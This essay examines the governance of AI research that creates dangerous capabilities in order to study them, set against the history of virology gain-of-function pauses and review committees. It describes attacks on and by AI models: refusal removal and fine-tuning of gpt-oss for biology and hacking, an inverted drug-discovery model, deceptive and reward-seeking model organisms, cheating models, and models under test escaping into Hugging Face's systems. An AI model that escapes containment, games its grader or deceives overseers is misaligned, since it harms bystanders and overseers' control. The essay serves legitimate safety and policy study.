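# Governing AI research that creates dangerous capabilities in order to study them

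## How can a safety test create the danger it looks for?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as attacking computer systems or helping to make a weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, often before a model is released, and the results help decide whether to release it. Testers want to know the most the model can do, because an attacker may get that much out of it. They remove its safeguards, connect it to tools, give it more computing time, and in some studies train it further in the harmful skill. This is called capability elicitation. When it succeeds, the testers may end up with a more dangerous model than they started with, along with the data and software that made it more dangerous.

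Virologists have argued over a similar problem for more than a decade. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, but the disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. The usual example is the work that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. A broader term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), covers legitimate life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The idea has since spread to neighbouring fields. For example, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* adapts it to machine-learning models that predict the properties of chemicals. The related term "information hazard" means a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a method that others could misuse. This risk exists even where nobody has built a dangerous organism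 or program.

Whether AI has its own gain-of-function research depends partly on the definition. A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, suggested that the counterpart would be giving AI systems abilities that "no sane person wants them to" have, such as telling real use from a test. The post also noted that if nobody does such research, nobody can check a safeguard before the first time it matters. One reader replied that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter, and that the question is how dangerous the gained function is. That seems the right question to ask about each testing method, along with the more practical question of what remains on the disk afterwards.

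### Why testers push a model to its limit

A model that can do harm may still score low on a test of harmful capabilities. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. On a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored roughly 20%. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported that after they trained away the model's refusals and improved its use of a web browser, it beat the experts. A company that looked only at the first score would have underestimated what people could do with the model after altering it.

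A model can also score misleadingly low for reasons other than refusal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's skill. The first part of the guide also points out that short tests may miss what a model does once it has tools and a long-running goal.

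A small or half-hearted test can easily miss a ten-percentage-point effect, so a low score could hide a serious risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what would happen if AI systems raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In its model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%, which adds some 12,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range for the higher figure of 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

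### Prompts, tools and unlocked models

The lightest methods do not change the model itself. Testers rewrite the prompt, let the model try a task many times, or use a program called a scaffold to connect it to tools such as a browser or a command line. Wallace and colleagues tried several of these methods on gpt-oss and saw little improvement. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts did not raise its biology scores. On hacking challenges, having the model choose the best of several possible next steps helped only slightly. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. That many attempts is feasible for someone searching open-source code at leisure, but would deter an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

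These methods produce prompts, scaffolds and transcripts that others could misuse. A prompt that works for the tester will work for anyone else with the same model, and the transcript of a successful test may contain the answer to a harmful question. Tests can also cause accidents when the model uses tools. The model acts inside a test environment, a set of isolated computers, and bystanders are safe only while the isolation holds. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models under test escaped their environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

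A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones. OpenAI made one by giving gpt-oss a short extra round of reinforcement learning, in which complying with unsafe requests earned a high score and so became more likely. The resulting model almost never refused, and it kept its general ability in science. OpenAI also used a helpful-only version of o3, one of its closed models, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

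Such a model contains no knowledge that the public version lacks, but anyone who copies its weights no longer has to defeat the safeguards. The hazard depends on what is already publicly available. Hobbyists and companies routinely publish "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, so one more in OpenAI's possession changes little. A helpful-only version of a closed frontier model has no public equivalent, so a thief or a disloyal employee would gain a great deal from it.

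### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower body of material, can produce an ability that testers meant only to measure. If a little training brings out knowledge the model had already absorbed, the testers have measured an existing ability, but if the skill comes from examples they wrote themselves, they have created it. There is no sharp line between the two cases, but it helps to ask how much expertise and data the testers had to put in, and whether a likely attacker could supply as much.

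Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, the means to collect harmful training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss for biology, with a web browser and a mix of public and in-house question sets. They trained another for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

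OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models already available (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its safety framework, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one in-house test and scored lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The extra training made hardly any difference in hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

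OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public without substantially advancing the frontier. The company gave the harmful training only to its own model, so its comparison understated how dangerous rival models could become. This error favors caution because it makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Relying on comparison is more troubling because, as the researchers warn, a series of releases, each barely ahead of the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a significant advance. The researchers also found that models struggle to run a cyberattack from start to finish, but less than a year later Hugging Face discovered that this was no longer true.

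OpenAI mostly measured dangerous capability rather than producing it. The researchers attributed most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and the use of the browser. In hacking, the model had never refused, so removing refusals could reveal little. But some of the biology gain was new ability, and the resulting weights scored better on these tests than most open models then available. OpenAI did not release those weights. It described the training only in outline because it judged that an outline helps attackers less than openness about the method helps everyone else.

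### A drug-discovery model in reverse

An older experiment cost far less. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had built MegaSyn, a program that proposes new molecules as possible drugs. MegaSyn normally rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease target and penalises it for predicted toxicity. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak about misuse. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues turned the penalty into a reward and steered the program towards compounds like the nerve agent VX.

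In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins reproduces the 2022 paper that he, Urbina and two co-authors wrote about the result. The output included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, none of which had been in the training data, along with many new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic. The authors withheld the details of how they had scored the molecules, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Spiez approved the text before submission. Ekins says the editor and reviewers then removed more from the paper, which the authors had already censored themselves.

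Nobody made any of the molecules, and the number is easy to overinterpret. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that anyone in computational drug design already knew that a program built to avoid toxicity can also be used to find toxic compounds. He added that such models cannot reliably predict whether a compound is practical to make, and that a weapon has to meet many requirements besides toxicity. The security scholar Margaret Kosal similarly argues in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that producing such compounds takes sophisticated chemistry and engineering, and that novel ones are harder to make than known ones. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, draws the fairest conclusion, that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a program and how productive the search then is, but did not establish that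 any particular new structure is toxic.

So the files from that night may be of little use, and the method was hardly secret among specialists. But the paper brought it to a much wider audience. Newspapers, podcasts and government bodies took it up, and the FBI called. Von Csefalvay feared that the attention would lead to regulation that hampers science without making anyone safer. Ekins credits the paper with getting people to engage with the problem, but asks whether it should have been published at all. He now recommends that researchers weigh benefit against risk before they start.

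### Models built to misbehave

In biology, a "model organism" is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about other species. In AI research, the term means a model that researchers train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it. Because the training is meant to produce the trait, no one can say that the model had it all along.

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) made the case for this practice at the AI company Anthropic. They worried most about deception, in which a model behaves well in training but pursues some other goal once people rely on it. They had no clear examples of this, and a model good at deception would hide the evidence. Researchers can get around this problem by making a model deceptive on purpose, because they then know what a working detector should find. In one proposed experiment, they would instruct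 a model to tell users that it hates them, then train it to be helpful and harmless despite that instruction. They would then test whether the hostile behaviour returned when a label indicated to the model that training was over.

The proposal was to start with heavy prompting and training towards the bad behaviour, then gradually reduce both. The amount still needed to produce the behaviour indicates how close ordinary models are to showing it, so producing the behaviour is also a way of measuring the risk. The most informative model organism is one that behaves badly after very little prompting or training.

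Hubinger and colleagues addressed the objection that building model organisms means creating models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. They answered that the models of 2023 could not cause serious harm even if deceptive. They planned to fine-tune existing models rather than train new ones, and did not expect this to make the models much more capable. If the organisms stayed unpublished, the remaining risk was that one might manipulate its makers or break out of its data centre. They also argued for starting early, while models were weak. This was a reasonable defence, but much of it would stop holding as models became more capable. The models that broke into Hugging Face were not model organisms, but they did roughly what the 2023 argument assumed models could not do.

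Later work has kept the scientific rationale. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to please the grader, the automated process that scores them in training, at the expense of users and developers. It trains two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One set says that the grader favours a certain style of code and users dislike it, and the other set swaps these preferences. If the two copies then write code differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

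The researchers needed models with known loyalties to check the method, so they trained three versions of gpt-oss, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. With the grader-pleasing version, swapping the grader's and users' preferences shifted the choice of coding style by 81 percentage points on short programming tasks. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

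The team also tested two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained until they cheated on programming tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The team then tested real training snapshots of o3, taken from a run without safety training. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

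Højmark and colleagues justify their model organisms by the need for a known right answer, but their main text does not discuss the hazard of building them. That omission matters little when the trained preference is about quotation marks. The Redwood models are more worrying, because their makers trained them to cheat and then shared them with another organisation. An organism's weights can be copied like any other file, and someone who connects one to real tools without knowing its history could cause harm by accident. Making organisms mild reduces that risk but also makes them less realistic. Højmark and colleagues concede that their organisms probably learned surface patterns and may not resemble a model with deep-seated preferences of the same kind.

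### The exam paper and its answer key

An attacker can use a test for a dangerous skill, with its scoring software, to check whether a model has that skill, and a developer can use it to train a model in the skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether AI agents can carry out biological work on a computer, including designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots. One of its tasks concerns evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The paper recommends curbing screening evasion in all models, though it would let accredited researchers have models with some of the other skills.

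Questions written for safety tests can also be used to train a dangerous model. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biological harm, its data included a public question set that its makers had published to help reduce malicious use. Writing new questions can put unpublished know-how on paper. To stop models from looking up the answers, Wallace and colleagues had scientists with doctorates write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. The scientists submitted more than a hundred, and 52 passed the checks. These procedures were ordinary laboratory work, but the same approach applied to more hazardous work would record practical know-how whose absence from the written record has helped to keep novices out.

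### Testing the people as well

Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. Researchers use them because a model's scores on test questions do not show whether a person could do anything with the answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase does not specify a study's design or exactly what the study estimates.

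Results so far depend heavily on whether the task is written or done in a laboratory. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that using mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task.

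Smaller trials are much harder to interpret. Before launching a model called Beam, its developer asked twenty novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon, ten using Beam and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives mean scores of 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so the difference comes entirely from three people, and the report acknowledges that it is not statistically significant. The developer took care that the scoring guide would not itself be an information hazard.

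The by-products of a trial like this include written plans and people who have practised making them. A novice who does well leaves knowing more, which no other method on this list can cause and deleting files cannot undo. The published finding is another by-product. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can help people with little biology training match or outperform experts on computer-based tasks. The paper classes this result as an "attention hazard" because it alerts people that a barrier has fallen. It defends publication on the grounds that concealment would hold back governance and access controls, and it gives only aggregated results, without operational detail.

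## When did virologists stop their own experiments, and what did stopping achieve?

Since 2012, virologists who study how dangerous viruses might become worse have stopped work three times. The first time, they chose to stop, but in 2014 and 2025 the US government stopped them by withholding money. The arguments over this research all go back to two studies of bird flu from 2011.

### What the ferret studies set out to learn

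H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but 59% of the 610 patients with confirmed cases between 2003 and early 2013 died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. The virus hardly ever spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* (Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), both groups wanted to identify genetic markers of spread among mammals so that health officials could watch for those markers in the viruses they collected.

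Both groups worked with ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do, and both produced a virus that spread between the animals in airborne droplets. Fouchier's team found that five to nine mutations were enough. The University of Minnesota's CIDRAP reported in *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012) that Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu, spread without killing the ferrets. Some of the mutations were already in viruses circulating in nature.

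Kawaoka saw the short list of mutations as a reason to continue. He told reporters that "nine is almost none" because flu mutates so easily, and that the risk existed in nature whether or not anyone studied it. Critics answered that a virus able to spread this way had been only a possibility and now existed in two laboratories. Neither study could show that the same changes would let H5N1 spread among people, and the researchers wanted to test other mammals next.

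### The moratorium of 2012

The public dispute began over publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, recommended that the journals leave out details that others could misuse. People soon began to ask whether the research should continue. On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on any research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

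They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments decide how to oversee it. Fouchier admitted that he and his colleagues also acted because they feared the government might stop them if they did not stop themselves, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea of a pause, based partly on a moratorium that genetic engineers agreed to in the 1970s. NIH and other US agencies also promised to observe the pause. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who directs CIDRAP, welcomed it but thought 60 days was far too short to agree on an international plan.

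In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a meeting that recommended extending the pause on H5N1 transmission research until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. This replaced a fixed end date with a condition, but left open who would decide when it had been met. In October 2012, three of the leading researchers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had done enough and that it was unreasonable to wait for all of them. On January 23, 2013, a group of 40 scientists declared the moratorium over, a little more than a year after it began.

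Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible". He said that no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that people who did or funded the research had dominated the official meetings. The editors of *Nature* made a similar but milder complaint, and regretted that nobody had carried out the kind of quantitative risk assessment common in the nuclear industry. But they said the year-long pause had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits and better explanations of laboratory precautions, as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) recounts.

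The pause gave at least the United States time to write new rules. The controversy had shown that the country had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pandemic pathogens. In March 2012 the government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern, reviving a recommendation that the NSABB had made in 2007. NIH then drafted a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund, discussed it with flu researchers that December, and issued it in February 2013. The framework set seven conditions. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers the first the most important: the virus must be one that could arise through natural evolution. If a virus would never exist outside the laboratory, studying it protects nobody, and the research becomes the only likely source of an outbreak. The framework became the model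 for later US policies, so it is the best candidate for a lasting result of the moratorium.

Other countries did not agree on a common standard. Dutch government advisers concluded that the precautions in Fouchier's original permit, an enhanced form of biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), were still adequate. BSL-3 is the second-highest of four levels of laboratory precautions. Canada's public health agency decided that viruses of this kind belonged in BSL-4, the highest. It decided this in January 2012, too early for the moratorium to have had much influence.

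The moratorium only delayed the experiments. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks, using Dutch money for the part of his work that NIH did not fund. He was the only researcher in the field who could say he would resume soon, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. Kawaoka had to wait for the American framework, but by the autumn of 2014 he had government approval for more transmission studies, which the government then paused.

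### Three laboratory accidents and the funding pause of 2014

In 2014 three safety failures came to light at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH. Laboratory staff shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated samples. Vials of smallpox virus turned up 35 years after they should have been removed or destroyed. A laboratory accidentally contaminated cultures of a milder bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reports that the CDC's director said such failures might indicate carelessness among scientists who handle dangerous pathogens every day.

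None of these accidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus. But in 2012 the flu researchers had defended their experiments by pointing to secure facilities and highly trained staff. Epstein notes that the CDC and NIH should have had the best-developed safety procedures of any laboratories in the country. If they could mix up samples, it was harder to rely on the same assurance from a laboratory holding a transmissible form of H5N1.

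The Cambridge Working Group urged fellow scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer approaches. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. They added that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right because the results of such research are often unexpected. That difficulty seems to support their opponents' case at least as much, since nobody can be confident that the risk is small without an accurate estimate of it.

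On October 17, 2014, the White House announced that the government would stop funding certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The pause applied to any project that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses, including mild influenza viruses, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a set of answers published that November by the health department (HHS), stated that computer modelling, work on isolated genes and ordinary testing of natural viruses could continue. Researchers on government contracts had to stop the affected work at once. For those with existing grants the pause was voluntary, but they would get no continuation money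 while it lasted, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014).

This time the condition for ending the pause was clear. The government had to hold a public review of risks and benefits, then adopt a new policy on funding gain-of-function research. Officials expected this to take 12 months.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause long overdue. He was concerned about experiments that could create a new, virulent and transmissible agent, and would have preferred to weigh their risks before they started. He did not object to work on dangerous pathogens in general. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, also supported the pause and called the risks "potentially extraordinary".

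### What the 2014 pause caught

NIH first identified 18 projects at 14 institutions that might fall under the pause. Their researchers soon complained that it covered the wrong work. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH, told the NSABB that scientists had no small animal in which to test treatments for MERS, which was then causing an outbreak in the Middle East. She had solved the same problem for SARS by producing a form of the virus that made mice sicker, but the pause kept her from doing this for MERS. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said that her stop-work order covered surveillance of circulating flu viruses. Both complaints appear in GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Kawaoka warned that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs (NPR, 2014).

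The surveillance problem came from how NIH had applied the pause, since the health department's answers said surveillance should continue unless it involved making natural viruses more harmful or transmissible. The MERS problem was harder to fix because a virus that makes mice sicker has, by definition, become more harmful to a mammal. Officials had written the rule with a human pandemic in mind, but its wording also covered a standard way of testing drugs.

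Any broad rule will stop some useful research. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) analysed about 7,000 papers in which researchers had strengthened or weakened pathogens, and found that about 24% concerned vaccine development. Researchers use the same techniques for both, and they cannot always predict which result they will get. This category is much wider than the research the government paused in 2014, so the 24% figure is little evidence of the harm that pause did, but it gives a rough sense of how much useful work a careless definition could stop.

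The government dealt with the MERS complaint by letting agency heads exempt any project judged "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". After two months, NIH allowed five studies of a mouse model for MERS and two influenza studies to resume, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). KRCU (2014) reported that Inglesby thought it reasonable to end the moratorium on coronavirus work, because nobody studying MERS or SARS was trying to make those viruses more contagious in humans. Fouchier's bird flu experiments stayed on hold.

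Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that 21 projects had been paused and that ten of them eventually received funding through exemptions, according to *Scientific American*'s *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. By the government's own test, almost half of the projects it had stopped were urgently necessary, so either the original pause was too broad or officials applied the test generously. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reported that its analyst could not establish with certainty which projects had ultimately paused.

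### Three years for a new framework

Officials had expected the review to take 12 months, but it took more than three years. It included two international symposia and a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages by a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific. The assessment was the kind of independent analysis that critics had found lacking in 2013, and it was probably the most valuable thing the pause produced. The NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. The government took another 19 months to turn them into P3CO, a framework for reviewing proposed research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding it. The framework was released on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

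Collins did not consider the new policy a significant change, since NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward", though he thought a proper review should disallow the experiments. Inglesby would have preferred to see the framework working before the government lifted the moratorium.

The pause also changed how some researchers worked. While it lasted, Kawaoka's group used a system without live virus to study mutations that might help bird flu adapt to mammals. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that he planned to propose testing the same mutations in the virus itself once the pause ended. The safer method let him pursue part of the question, but he did not regard it as a full substitute. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University who had opposed the pause, said that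 nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have moved the field forward. It is therefore hard to measure how much the pause set back research or improved safety, since nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented.

Shea had warned that a funding pause might push the research to countries with fewer restrictions. Fouchier's experience suggests that American funding could also extend American restrictions abroad, since NIH sent stop-work orders to him in Rotterdam. In 2017 he still hoped to resubmit the proposals that the pause had blocked. But the US government had only encouraged privately funded researchers to stop, and it had no power over work funded by other governments. Schuerger and colleagues found US-affiliated authors on about half of the papers in their wider survey, which roughly indicates how much research an American pause could miss.

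### COVID-19 and the suspension of 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument and made it far more political. Whether the virus came from a laboratory is still in dispute. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that it probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority found both a natural origin and a research accident plausible.

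Part of the dispute concerned the 2014 pause. NIH had funded a project by the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit, on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In one experiment, researchers modified a bat virus and showed that the result could infect human cells. Some critics later argued that the pause should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the modification had not made it more transmissible. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly agreed that the project fell outside the pause. The case shows that whether a pause covers an experiment can depend on how "gain of function" is defined, though it does not show where COVID-19 came from.

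On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which directed funding agencies to suspend or review work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing oversight policy. The unsettled question of COVID-19's origin had helped produce a much broader stop than the accidents of 2014 had, one no longer limited to three kinds of virus. In June NIH told grant holders to report any activity that met the new definition, including unfunded collaborations. They had less than two weeks to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*.

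Supporters of tighter limits argue that a single accident could harm people around the world, and that computer modelling and other safer methods can answer many of the same questions. Senator Rand Paul, who had repeatedly proposed an independent agency to review risky research before the government funds it, welcomed NIH's action. Reason (2025) reported that some critics of the research thought the order too weak and wanted an immediate ban on federal funding.

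In July 2025 NIH announced that it was suspending 40 projects. Even some critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. About half the projects involved tuberculosis, according to a *Science* report that the Chinese news site Huxiu published in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous new epidemic. Researchers on other suspended projects were studying antibodies against deadly viruses and did not work with the pathogens directly. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

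This list is difficult to defend as a safety measure. A suspension aimed at preventing pandemics should not affect tuberculosis research most, because tuberculosis is unlikely to cause one. A drug-resistant strain could still harm people, and a case-by-case review might have found good reasons to stop some of the experiments. The inclusion of antibody projects suggests that officials selected by topic or keyword more than by what the experiments could create, though NIH has not shown publicly how it chose.

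The order also made it unclear whether the existing oversight rules still applied. A 2024 policy was due to replace them on May 6, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, but that policy was now under revision. The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025, but the White House did not approve a replacement until July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

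A new policy ended the earlier pause in 2017. In 2026 NIH said the 40 projects would stay suspended while agencies worked out how to apply the latest policy. By then their researchers had waited more than a year without a clear way to resume work. The suspension gave policymakers time and eventually led to new rules, but nobody has shown that it reduced the risk of a pandemic. When NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases in October 2026, it also limited the search for natural threats by banning the network from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

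## How well did the virology review committees work?

Each time scientists or officials stopped this research, they said they needed time to work out how to oversee it. The United States had been trying to do that since 2004, when a National Research Council committee published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report. The committee warned that others could misuse legitimate biological research and recommended a system for reviewing "experiments of concern". *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the country's later policies on dual-use research to this report.

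The NSABB built on the report and helped establish the term "dual-use research of concern". It has up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. The board considers questions at the government's request, and its advice is not binding. It does not routinely review individual projects, so research institutions and the agencies that fund them were responsible for doing so.

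### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The government issued two DURC policies, one in 2012 for federal funding agencies and one in 2014 for the institutions that carry out the research. Both applied to projects that used any of 15 listed agents and toxins in any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or a vaccine against it less effective. Researchers had to recognize when the policies covered their own projects. A committee at their institution then assessed the risk and drafted a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency approved the plan.

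A list is easy to apply but must be kept up to date. Every agent on the DURC list was also a "select agent", which laboratories may hold only if they register and accept inspections. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, explains why new viruses tend to be missing from the select agent list. Health officials told the auditors that adding the COVID-19 virus would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories with reporting and inspections during the pandemic. By law, the health department can suspend those requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days. A dangerous new virus may therefore stay off the list just as many laboratories begin to experiment on it.

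### P3CO's three cases

P3CO used criteria instead of a list to define which research it covered. In January 2017 the White House recommended that departments funding research on enhanced pandemic pathogens set up their own reviews, but only the health department (HHS) did so, according to the Congressional Research Service. The HHS framework applied to research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. The pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and someone had to have made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and vaccine production.

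The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether it met this definition. If it did, the agency sent the proposal to a review group coordinated by ASPR, the department's preparedness agency. The group applied eight criteria, including that the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. It then made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject.

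By September 2022, almost five years after the framework began, the group had reviewed three proposals. All three were about influenza and came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. The 2014 pause had interrupted two of the projects, and both went ahead. The group found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after a revision replaced the enhanced pathogens with other methods. The group had therefore turned down none of the proposals, although its review may have helped make one experiment safer.

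The low number does not prove that agencies were keeping work from the group. The NSABB had advised in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review, and the framework's definition closely followed that advice. But the group could review only what agencies sent it, so HHS could not know what the group had missed. GAO found that HHS had also never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials thought it clear enough, yet NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion.

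The group also worked in private. HHS did not disclose its members' names or qualifications, partly because staff associated with gain-of-function research had received threats. HHS kept the group's deliberations confidential to protect researchers' ideas and encourage frank criticism. These are sensible reasons for withholding names and unfunded proposals, but HHS could have published the members' fields of expertise and explained how they applied the criteria. Without that information, GAO could not judge whether the group had the expertise it needed. A later GAO report found that HHS still did not routinely publish key details about risks and precautions, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*.

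The NSABB, which reviewed the framework at about the same time as GAO, warned in 2023 that concentrating on pathogens both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead agencies to overlook other research that might produce a pandemic pathogen. A virus that kills a small share of those it infects can still kill a great many people if it spreads worldwide. The board's draft findings also noted that agencies referred few projects and that the government saw little of the privately funded work, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

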